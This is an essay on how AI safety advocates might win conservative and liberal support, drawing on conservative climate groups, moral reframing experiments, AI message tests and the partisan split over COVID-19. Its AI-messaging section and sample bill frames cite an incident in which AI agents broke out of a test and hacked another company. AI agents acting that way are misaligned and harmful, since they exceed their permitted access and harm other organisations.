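ClearPath began with a similar aim but dropped it. Faison gave $165 million to the foundation and $10 million to a related political nonprofit, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Republican Pours Money Into U.S. Climate, Clean Energy Foundation*. His first social media campaign tried to make Republicans worry about climate change, and he later called it a waste of time and money, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups. He then promoted technologies his party already liked. "We don't need to agree on climate to agree on conservative clean energy," he says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Republicans learn to love clean energy?* CRES and the American Conservation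 Coalition, which recruits young conservatives, took a broadly similar approach.

The Climate Leadership Council had a more ambitious plan. James Baker and George Shultz, both former Republican secretaries of state, proposed a fee of $40 on each ton of carbon dioxide, collected where fuel enters the economy. The government would return all the money in equal payments, initially about $2,000 a year for a family of four. Imports from countries without a similar fee would face a charge at the border, and Congress would repeal many existing carbon rules. Several oil companies supported the plan, but Congress never voted on it.

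In 2018 the House voted 229 to 180 for a resolution by Steve Scalise, a Republican leader, that condemned carbon taxes. Only six Republicans opposed it, although the Climate Solutions Caucus had more than 40 Republican members. The caucus had grown quickly because members joined in pairs, one from each party, and did not have to support any particular bill. Its Republican founder, Carlos Curbelo, lost his seat that November, and roughly half of its other Republicans also left Congress.

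Conservative opponents attacked the groups as well as their proposals. Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, accused republicEn and others of being Democrats in disguise, according to R Street Institute's *Climate change fighters turn to Republicans*. InfluenceWatch makes the related complaint that left-leaning foundations have funded republicEn's host centre.

### A field experiment with conservative speakers

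The best evidence that such speakers can change voters' opinions comes from *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature Climate Change*. The study took place in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes in those districts would receive online video advertisements, according to The Journalist's Resource.

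The campaign ran from 19 July to 20 August 2019. Its speakers were Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center think tank. Keys talked about military bases threatened by rising seas. According to Grist, the advertisers aimed the videos at conservatives with middling views on climate. People in the chosen ZIP codes received an average of about seven each.

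The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in the ZIP codes with advertisements. Among the 540 Republicans in the second group, 40% of those in the advertising areas said global warming was real, compared with 33% elsewhere. In the advertising areas, 29% thought humans caused it, compared with 19% elsewhere, and 41% thought it would harm future generations, compared with 25%.

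These are large effects for a month of online advertising, but the sample of Republicans was small. If about 270 of them lived in each set of areas, the simple margin of error on each difference would be roughly eight points. The true margin may be wider because the researchers randomized whole ZIP codes rather than individuals, or narrower if the earlier survey helped them adjust for existing differences. The 16-point effect is the least likely to be due to chance.

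It's also unclear how much the speakers mattered, because nobody in the experiment saw the same facts presented by a liberal or a neutral scientist. Democrats in the advertising areas were 6 points more likely to say that warming was real and 9 points more likely to say that humans caused it, almost the same gains as Republicans made. The videos may have worked mainly by drawing people's attention to the subject. Goldberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people trust members of their own group, which may well be true, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

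The researchers did not follow people long enough to learn how long the effects lasted, and they did not test solidly Republican districts, where the primary often decides who wins the seat. The main results concern beliefs about warming rather than votes or support for a particular law. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that changing people's beliefs does not always change their support for policies.

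Republican opinion can also shift substantially without such a campaign. Grist's *Despite Trump, more Republicans grasp that climate change is our fault* describes a 2018 survey report by researchers at Yale and George Mason, which found that moderate Republicans' acceptance of human-caused warming had risen 14 points since the previous autumn. Anthony Leiserowitz, who also worked on the advertising experiment, pointed to the party's leaders to explain the rise. If he is right, a leader can fairly easily undo the effect of a month of videos.

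### Laws that Republicans already favoured

Conservative groups have had more success with narrow laws. President Trump signed the Energy Act of 2020 as part of a large spending package. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee described it as the first broad update of national energy policy in 13 years. The act authorised research and demonstration projects in energy storage, advanced nuclear power, carbon capture, renewable energy and other fields. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat, led the work in the Senate.

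Powell, Kersey and Nelson (2021), in their account of the law for ClearPath, describe how committee staff combined the parts of a House bill and a Senate bill that had the most agreement. Lawmakers then attached the result to spending legislation that Congress had to pass. ClearPath had lobbied for many of the law's programmes, but the Senate had already passed an energy bill from Murkowski by 85 to 12 in 2016. The group probably did more to help with the details and give Republicans confidence than to change anyone's position.

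Nuclear power has won even broader support from both parties. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which aims to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Carbon capture also has Republican support, partly because oil and gas companies can use it. Some of its opponents are on the left. In 2025 Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Scott Perry, a Republican, proposed repealing the tax credits for carbon capture, according to Inside Climate News' *Some Republicans Defend Clean Energy Tax Credits from Trump Administration Cuts*.

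The spending package of 2020 went beyond subsidies and also required an 85% cut, over about 15 years, in hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Many Republicans supported the rule. American manufacturers had asked for it because they already made the replacements, so conservative climate groups can't take most of the credit. But it shows that Republicans will accept a binding limit when the affected industry wants one.

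### Letters and votes in 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits paid for projects in many Republican districts, and some observers thought this would protect the credits. Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican energy regulator, wrote in August 2024 that repeal of the solar credit was "extremely unlikely", according to Grist. Republicans then won both houses of Congress and the presidency, and party leaders put cuts to the credits into a budget bill that also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts.

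| Date in 2025 | Appeal | Signers | How they voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Letter asking for "targeted and pragmatic" changes to the credits | 21 House Republicans | 20 for the House bill on 22 May; all 21 for the final law on 3 July |
| 9 April | Letter warning against full repeal | 4 Republican senators | 3 for the bill, 1 against, on 1 July |
| 14 May | Statement defending the credits against the House draft | 14 of the 21 House Republicans | 13 for the House bill; 1 missed the vote |
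| June | Letter asking senators to soften cuts the House had passed | 13 House Republicans | All for the final law |

The May bill passed by 215 to 214, so a single signer of the March letter could have stopped it by voting no. Andrew Garbarino, who led the letter and co-chairs the Climate Solutions Caucus, missed the vote but had intended to support the bill, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. The only Republicans who voted no in July were Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick (Eno Center for Transportation, *House Passes $3.4T Budget Reconciliation Bill, POTUS to Sign Tomorrow*), and neither had signed the letter.

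Party leaders had reason to expect this. Days after the March letter, one of its signers, Buddy Carter of Georgia, said of the credits, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*). His district had seven projects linked to the climate law and 4,462 jobs. Other signers cared more about different parts of the bill. Mike Lawler of New York called a larger deduction for state and local taxes his "number one focus in Washington" (The Hill, *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits*). Don Bacon of Nebraska said he had to weigh the bill as a whole (The New Republic, 2025, *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy*).

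Their constituents had not turned against clean energy. The New Republic found Yale opinion estimates for eight of the signers' districts, and at least 58% of voters in each were worried about global warming. Members in safe Republican seats had more to fear from a primary opponent than from these voters. The signers had also defended the credits only with arguments about jobs, investment and electricity bills. Neither the House Republicans' letter (2025) nor the Senate Republicans' letter (2025) mentions climate change.

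The senators did somewhat better. Murkowski, John Curtis of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas voted for the bill, while Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it (Congressional Record (2025)). Vice President Vance broke the 50–50 tie. *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables* (Davidson, Cama and Portuondo (2025)) describes how Curtis, Murkowski, Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst persuaded leaders before the vote to drop a new tax on wind and solar projects. They also got developers 12 months to start construction, instead of the 60 days in the House bill.

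The difference was probably leverage. Leaders needed Murkowski's vote and were not sure of it. In the House, members on the right who wanted deeper cuts threatened to vote no, and the bill moved towards them. Andrew Mills of the American Conservation Coalition's political arm told The Hill that the moderates were "pragmatic individuals" and that their votes weren't surprising. An environmental group that relies on good relations with Republicans may find it hard to be harsher, but that gave the signers little reason to expect punishment from such groups.

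The final law kept many credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture while cutting those for wind, solar and electric cars, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). The favored technologies closely match ClearPath's priorities.

### Too late, or too close to the party line

One explanation for these limited results is that the groups started too late. Six of the seven began after the fight over Waxman–Markey and Inglis's defeat, when Republican politicians already knew that climate policy was dangerous for them. The 1990 acid rain law offers some support for this view. In 1988 Senators John Heinz, a Republican, and Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, sponsored a study of market methods for reducing pollution, and the Environmental Defense Fund then worked with President Bush's advisers on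 tradable permits. Their collaboration produced a binding limit on pollution, but the parties still split on climate soon afterwards.

The Evangelical Climate Initiative does not fit well with the explanation that these groups started too late. It began in 2006, three months before Gore's film reached cinemas, when the partisan gap was much smaller than it is now, and other evangelicals still organised against it almost at once. But the Kyoto debate had taken place nine years earlier, so perhaps even the earliest group was late.

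The evidence better fits the alternative explanation, that the groups protected only what their party already liked. This accounts for the nuclear and carbon capture laws, the failure of every carbon tax proposal, and most of the pattern of cuts in 2025. Wind power in Iowa is a partial exception, because the industry there was large enough that the state's senators defended it. Republican opposition also doesn't seem to rest mainly on doubts about the science. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* counted 6,351 congressional speeches from 1994 to 2023 in which Republicans argued that climate solutions would not work, while outright denials of warming were relatively rare.

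The two explanations are compatible because a party's preferences can change. In Zaller's account of abortion, activists changed them over about two decades. The climate groups mostly took Republican preferences as given, and by 2012 they may have had little choice.

### Recruiting conservatives on AI

If timing was the main problem, AI safety advocates should recruit conservatives now. So far, Republican voters have not followed Trump in opposing regulation, and the party will choose a new presidential nominee in 2028. The climate groups also relied heavily on people who had left office, including Inglis, Baker, Shultz and Keys. Sitting politicians such as Hawley and Obernolte can write bills and threaten to vote against other bills, which retired officials can't.

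If the groups won only what Republicans already wanted, an early start on AI safety will help less. Conservative allies might then help win funding for testing, protection against AI-assisted biological weapons, or rules that some developers have requested. They would be unlikely to deliver a halt to advanced AI development, whoever made the case for it, though advocates who want a halt could still gain from their support on other measures.

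The 2025 defeat of the tax credits is a limited warning for AI safety laws. Congress cut the credits through a budget bill that could not be filibustered, whereas opponents of a safety standard would normally need 60 Senate votes to repeal it. A standard passed with Republican support could therefore survive even if some of those Republicans later changed their minds. The budget of the agency enforcing it would be easier to cut.

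Conservative allies were more effective on AI, where their party had not yet settled its position, than on the energy credits. On the day the Senate approved the cuts to the credits, it also removed the proposed ban on state AI laws from the same budget bill. Republican governors had publicly opposed the ban, and senators could vote on it separately from the tax cuts, whereas Ernst's amendment on the energy credits never came to a vote. Trump had also promised in his campaign to end the credits, while few Republican voters had heard of the AI ban.

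## Whether messages tailored to conservatives or liberals work

The conservative climate groups mostly changed who was speaking or what they asked for. Advocates can also keep the same request and change the argument for it. Advocates of AI audits might talk to conservatives about the nation and the family, and to liberals about fairness and the power of large companies. Researchers have tested such tailoring since the early 2010s, mostly on environmental questions, and the larger tests have generally found smaller effects than the early ones.

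### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, holds that people's moral judgments draw on a handful of basic concerns. Most of the experiments use a list of five:

- **Care:** protecting other people from harm.
- **Fairness:** treating people justly and returning what they give.
- **Loyalty:** standing by one's group, including one's country.
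- **Authority:** respecting duty, rank and the law.
- **Purity:** keeping bodies, places and sacred things free of contamination. People often feel disgust when someone violates it.

In surveys, American liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. These are differences of degree. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the values emphasized by the side that usually opposes it.

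In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) first studied how Americans argue about the environment by having assistants rate 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles. Both relied more on care than on any of the other four concerns. Perhaps conservatives had been hearing arguments better suited to liberals.

### The experiments that found an effect

Feinberg and Willer then recruited 308 people through Craigslist and randomly gave each of them one of three texts. A "care" text described the harm people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. A "purity" text described how contaminated the environment had become, with pictures of a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage. The comparison group read a history of neckties.

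Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of environmental attitudes than those who read the care text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read a text about neckties. Liberals' scores did not differ significantly between the texts. The comparison with the necktie text is fairer because it measures the purity text's effect against no message at all. Support for environmental laws, which matters more to campaigners, was 0.29 points higher after the purity text than after the necktie text, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

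The sample also included few strong conservatives. Participants averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The results for "conservatives" are statistical estimates for people one standard deviation to the right of that average, at about 4.4, which is just to the right of the scale's midpoint of 4.

Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the method to other issues. Conservatives supported universal health insurance more after reading that uninsured people spread disease, and liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces give poor people a fair chance. When they asked people to write arguments that would persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten used the other side's values, even with a cash prize for the best entry.

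Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016) tested a patriotic message that asked readers to show love of country by protecting America's natural environment. Conservatives who read it moved towards environmentalist positions. In a 2019 review, Feinberg and Willer called moral reframing an effective way to communicate across political divides, but they had produced much of the evidence themselves, so tests by other researchers deserve at least as much weight.

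### Larger tests and weaker results

In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Participants read a case for climate policy based on the risks of warming, jobs and innovation, stronger communities, or health. The researchers measured support for government policy, willingness to change one's own behaviour, and willingness to be active as a citizen. None of the other arguments worked reliably better than the one based on climate risk, overall or among people who doubted that climate change was serious. A few of the larger effects among doubters were negative, but they were not statistically significant.

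Bernauer and McGrath did not test purity or patriotism, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies. It is stronger evidence against the broader idea, popular among climate campaigners, that emphasizing a different benefit will win over people who don't care about the original one.

Political campaigns apply the same idea more generally through microtargeting, which uses data about voters to choose which message each person sees. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested it with more than 5,000 people. Some saw the message that earlier tests had predicted would work best for someone of their age, gender and party, some saw the message that had worked best overall, and some saw one picked at random. Targeting outperformed the alternatives by roughly 70% on average, but mainly on one of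 the two policies, an immigration bill. Choosing by a single characteristic worked as well as choosing by several. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News. Advocates who tailor messages by party alone would probably get most of whatever advantage targeting offers.

Language models can now write a separate message for each reader, but this does not seem to help much either. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages with and without information about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found shifts of 2.5 to 4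 points and no sign that customized messages did better than a single generic one.

Some tests do favour tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* matched advertisements to readers' personalities and estimated that matching would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But it measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether they changed their minds.

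The broadest evidence comes from campaigns' own tests. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They had the complete archive, including the failures that researchers often leave unpublished. The advertisements' effects differed by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would do best. Moral reframing may be an equally poor guide, so advocates should use it to draft messages and then test them.

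### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Most experiments show people one message without an opposing one. McCright and colleagues (2016) tested four arguments for climate action, based on the economy, national security, Christian stewardship and health, alongside a message that denied the problem. The four arguments had little or no effect on people's beliefs, while the denial message reduced belief in climate change, especially among conservatives. AI safety advocates should expect opposing messages too, since the AI industry's super PACs can afford to answer any message that seems to be working.

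Party cues are a further problem. Cohen's welfare experiment suggests that conservatives will judge even a conservative argument for AI audits partly by what Trump has said about them. Feinberg and Willer wondered whether their purity text worked because conservatives took its author for a fellow conservative. If so, the values in the text worked partly as a party cue, and a known Democrat might not persuade conservatives with the same words. The same question remains open for the 2019 climate advertisements, which used conservative speakers.

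The effect of a message also fades as people forget it. As a rough example, suppose a message shifts its readers by 4 points immediately afterwards, half of the intended voters read it (an invented figure), and a fifth of the effect survives the week. Opinion in the whole group then moves by 4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4 points. A campaign can repeat its message, but its opponents can also repeat theirs.

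Bernauer and McGrath think people enter framing experiments having already heard most of the arguments, so new ones have little effect. They say new arguments might still work on people who know little about an issue or hold weak opinions on it. Many voters are still in that position on AI safety, so messages may work better now than they will after several years of party argument. But for the same reason, opponents can also persuade these voters more easily.

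### Correcting beliefs about the other party

Another technique is to leave the policy argument alone and tell people what the other side actually thinks. Two 2026 studies tried this with chatbots that played a party supporter.

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 248 Democrats to guess how a typical Republican would answer six questions about the environment. On a scale from 1 to 5, their guesses averaged 2.16, while the 252 Republicans rated themselves 3.73 on average. Republicans guessed much more accurately, putting Democrats at 3.96 when the Democrats' own average was 4.15. The questions measured how much people think about the environment when they buy things, so the result is only weak evidence of Republicans' views on climate laws. The Republicans may also have given answers that made them look good.

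Each participant then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party. Their guesses became 0.39 points more accurate, and their rating of the other party on a 100-point feeling thermometer rose by 4.3. This part had no comparison group, but a later experiment with 679 Democrats did. Those who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 on average, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. The chatbots were not especially accurate. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08 on the environmental questions, well below real Republicans, but the Democrats' first guesses were so far off that talking to it still made them more accurate.

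In another experiment, 67% of people who had talked to a chatbot from the other party chose a real conversation with an opponent over three minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 61% of people who had discussed cats and dogs. But when Lira Luttges and colleagues contacted 924 Democrats again after a week, only about a fifth of the extra warmth remained by one measure. By the measure they had planned in advance, the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

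In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American participants each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. At the start, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them narrowed this gap by 5.3 points compared with talking to one from their own party that agreed. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

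Participants' positions on the issues did not change, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later. On this evidence, the technique doesn't win support for a policy. It could still help to keep AI safety bipartisan, because a Democrat who hears a Republican call for AI audits may stop being suspicious of the other party's support. There is cross-party support to point to, since majorities of both parties' voters want more regulation of AI. But neither experiment asked about AI rules, so they don't show whether partisans misjudge each other on AI as badly as Democrats misjudged Republicans on green shopping.

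### Tests of AI messages

Advocacy groups and political consultants have done much of the testing of messages about AI, and most of them have a stake in the results. Three of the more detailed tests are reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), and *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026).

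| Test | Who was behind it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Staff of the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to mobilise over AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations | Compared themes such as jobs, children and extinction with 1,063 people |
| Toscano and Stone | The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption | Surveyed almost 6,200 people, with extra samples in six mostly Republican states |
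| Engagious | Engagious, a research firm, which did not name its client | Played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who rated them moment by moment on a dial |

Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs and children were the most promising themes for getting people to act. Existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and take little interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. That was in late 2025, and events may have made existential risk a stronger theme since then.

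Engagious's first script, in July 2026, argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script, in August, replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and published no figures, so it's unclear how much this change mattered. Still, conservatives responded better to an incident, which both parties can check, than to warnings from an industry they distrust.

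In the same focus groups, conservatives accepted specific measures, such as incident reports and an emergency off switch, more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently. The argument that AI is dehumanizing appealed to both sides, and slightly more to liberals, although it resembles the purity concern that the theory assigns to conservatives. Conservatives worried more about China than liberals did, and some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind it. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is surprising given how many Republicans tell pollsters that the country should act alone.

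Opponents of AI regulation usually argue that it could weaken the US lead over China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping that lead. Most chose stricter rules, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, according to the firm's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

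Toscano and Stone showed voters quotations from public figures without the names. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. 35% agreed with David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies win, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI development as a moral obligation. The quotations differ in more than their values, since the pope's is easy to agree with because it doesn't call for government action. The results for the pope's and Hawley's quotations don't show whether a religious or populist argument would raise support for a law.

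Their candidate experiment came closer. Toscano and Stone told each person about one candidate, with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favoured Democrats who would do the same. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral on preemption, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed candidates who supported it. Toscano and Stone concede that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Child safety is also a very different issue from loss of control.

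The parties are also testing messages to help them win elections. In late October 2026, Democrats planned a $4 million advertising campaign on AI against Republicans in competitive House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). After the election, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*). Trump's pollster Tony Fabrizio had advised Republican candidates to stress the conditions they would put on data centres (Isenstadt, 2026, *Scoop*). A message that gains Democrats votes by blaming Trump for AI's dangers could do well in their tests and still make Republican voters less willing to support a safety law.

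### One rule in two frames

Take a rule that makes the largest AI developers accept independent testing of their models before release and report serious incidents to the government within 48 hours. A version for conservatives might read:

> America should lead the world in AI, and the companies building it should answer to the American people. In July, one company's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. This bill requires companies to get independent testing of the most powerful models before release and to report serious incidents to the government within 48 hours. Companies that handle dangerous technology on American soil have a duty to the country.

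A version for liberals might read:

> A few very rich companies are taking risks with AI that could hurt millions of people who had no say. In July, one company's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. This bill requires independent testing before the most powerful models are released, and a report to the government within 48 hours when something goes seriously wrong. The people who could be harmed deserve protection, and the companies should not be the judges of whether their own models are safe.

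The conservative version opens and closes with appeals to loyalty and duty, and the liberal version with appeals to care and fairness. The two middle sentences, which state the facts and the rule, are the same in both. The conservative version also follows the dial test results by naming specific requirements and avoiding the word "regulation".

A proper test would randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to read one of three texts, either one of the two above or a plain version with only the middle sentences. It would measure support for the rule immediately and again a few weeks later, and some participants would also read an industry reply. To reliably detect a 4-point difference between two versions, researchers would need roughly 2,350 people per version in each party, or about 14,000 in all (assuming 80% power, the usual 5% significance level and about 60% support for the rule). With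 100 people per version, about the number in each group of the purity experiment, they could reliably detect only differences of around 19 points or more.

### Whether different messages cost trust

Advocates can truthfully emphasize different benefits to different audiences, telling one that audits protect the country and another that they protect workers. But telling conservatives that audits will help America get ahead of China while telling liberals that audits will slow the race misleads at least one of them. The China argument is the most likely to lead to such contradictions, because it can easily become an argument against the international agreements that many safety advocates want.

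There is less research on trust than on persuasion. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not cancel the advantage of advertisements matched to people's personalities, so people may not react against tailoring itself. But *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain judged campaign outreach more harshly when it was meant to persuade them. Neither experiment showed the same person two versions of an advocate's message side by side, as a hostile journalist would.

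Legislators and their staff are the people most likely to see both the conservative and liberal versions of a message, and a safety group depends on their trust for years. A sensible precaution is to write nothing for one party that the group would be embarrassed to read aloud to the other.

The evidence also suggests that advocates may not need separate messages for conservatives and liberals. Liberals in the purity experiment were no less supportive after reading a text written for conservatives, although the sample was small. Engagious reports that one script worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with present harms, then described a real incident, and then proposed specific rules. If tailoring by party adds as little as the larger studies suggest, a group with limited money would do better to test many versions of a common message and use the best one for everyone.

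## How COVID-19 divided the parties within weeks

Climate change divided Congress several years before it divided voters. COVID-19 could kill supporters of either party, and Congress at first responded almost unanimously, but researchers found clear differences between Republican and Democratic voters one week after President Trump declared a national emergency. The pandemic is the best recent test of the idea that a bad enough AI accident would bring the parties together.

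### The first weeks

Health officials confirmed the first American case in January 2020. In early March Congress approved $8.3 billion of emergency health spending, by 415 to 2 in the House and 96 to 1 in the Senate. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. On 25 March the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the CARES Act, which provided about $2.2 trillion in relief to households, businesses and hospitals.

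Governors of both parties closed schools, and Ohio's Mike DeWine, a Republican, was among the first. States with Republican governors were slower to order social distancing, according to *Conservative Media Use and COVID-19 Related Behavior*, but most states had stay-at-home orders by the end of March. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* describes broad public agreement on closing schools, cancelling sports events and restricting international travel.

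Politicians were voting alike but talking about the pandemic differently. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, tested whether software could identify the party of a member of Congress from the text and date of a tweet about the pandemic. It was right 76% of the time, according to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*. Democrats wrote more about public health and American workers, and Republicans wrote more about China and businesses. The difference peaked in mid-February, about a month before California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order. Differences in wording don't necessarily mean the parties disagreed about policy, and a Republican who blamed China was not denying the danger, but each party's voters were hearing about a somewhat different problem.

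The parties then split openly over remedies. Trump had compared the virus to seasonal flu, and on 24 March he said he wanted the economy open by Easter, less than three weeks away. On 17 April, a day after his own administration published guidelines for gradual reopening, he posted calls to "liberate" Minnesota, Michigan and Virginia, three states with Democratic governors. Masks also divided people, although they cost almost nothing. Federal health officials first advised the public against wearing them, then reversed the advice on 3 April. Trump announced the new recommendation and said he would not follow it.

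### How voters behaved

*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 adults, conducted from 20 to 23 March 2020, on 38 behaviours, worries and policy preferences. Among people of similar age, income, education and location, Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be avoiding contact with other people, 12 points more likely to be avoiding gatherings, and 9 points more likely to be washing their hands more often. For nearly every behaviour, party made more difference than education or income. A statistical procedure that selected the best predictors from 87 candidates chose being a Democrat for 31 of the 38 outcomes. The next most frequent choice, having only a high school education, was selected for 17.

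The parties agreed on some things in the same survey. Overall, 77% of people were avoiding gatherings, so most Republicans probably were too. The parties did not differ on aid to firms or limits on domestic travel. They differed on the remedies that matched their existing politics. Democrats were keener on paid sick leave and public payment for tests and treatment, and Republicans on import taxes and restrictions on international travel.

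Some people may have misreported their own behaviour to suit their party. *Polarization and public health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other places. It compared strongly Republican counties (the 90th percentile of Trump's 2016 vote share) with strongly Democratic ones (the 10th), adjusting for local rules, population density and COVID cases. People in the Republican counties made 11.5% more visits in the week of 6 April and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May. There was no similar gap in 2019.

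In early April, Allcott and colleagues also asked 2,000 people to predict the number of new cases that month, and offered about half of them money for accuracy. The money did not shrink the gap between the parties' predictions, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats really did expect different numbers of cases.

None of these studies proves that party loyalty caused the behaviour. The virus first struck Democratic-leaning cities with international connections, so many Republicans initially had less reason to be careful. But local danger alone can't explain the later differences. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties between October 2020 and February 2021. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found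 that the parties' behaviour and beliefs had still not converged by February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying.

In 2014, when Barack Obama was president, more Republicans than Democrats worried about Ebola. Gadarian and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that the COVID gap came from fixed attitudes to public health.

### A vaccine that lost the party behind it

In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture vaccines while they were still testing them. Regulators authorised the first one in December. Republican politicians were proud of the programme. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* covers 14,519 tweets that state and federal legislators sent between February and early December 2020. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tweet about the programme's success and its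 "record time". Some of the early doubts about the vaccines came from Democrats. Kamala Harris, then the party's candidate for vice president, said she would not take Trump's word alone that a vaccine was safe.

Then Joe Biden became president and his administration ran the vaccination campaign. In April 2021 Republicans remained hesitant about getting vaccinated, according to CBS News' *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy ticks down but many remain opposed* (2021). Pink, Chu and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that unvaccinated Republicans were more willing to get the vaccine after an endorsement from Republican politicians than after one from Democrats. But when Trump recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama that August, part of the crowd booed him.

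In September 2021 Biden ordered large employers to require vaccination or weekly testing. Every Republican senator and two Democrats voted that December to overturn the rule, and the Supreme Court blocked it a month later. The mandate probably hardened Republican opposition to vaccination but can't have started it, because Republican hesitancy came first.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, estimated the split's possible effect on deaths. They matched 2017 voter files to 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021. They used deaths from 2018 and 2019 to calculate how many to expect in each county, party and age group, then counted the deaths above that level during the pandemic.

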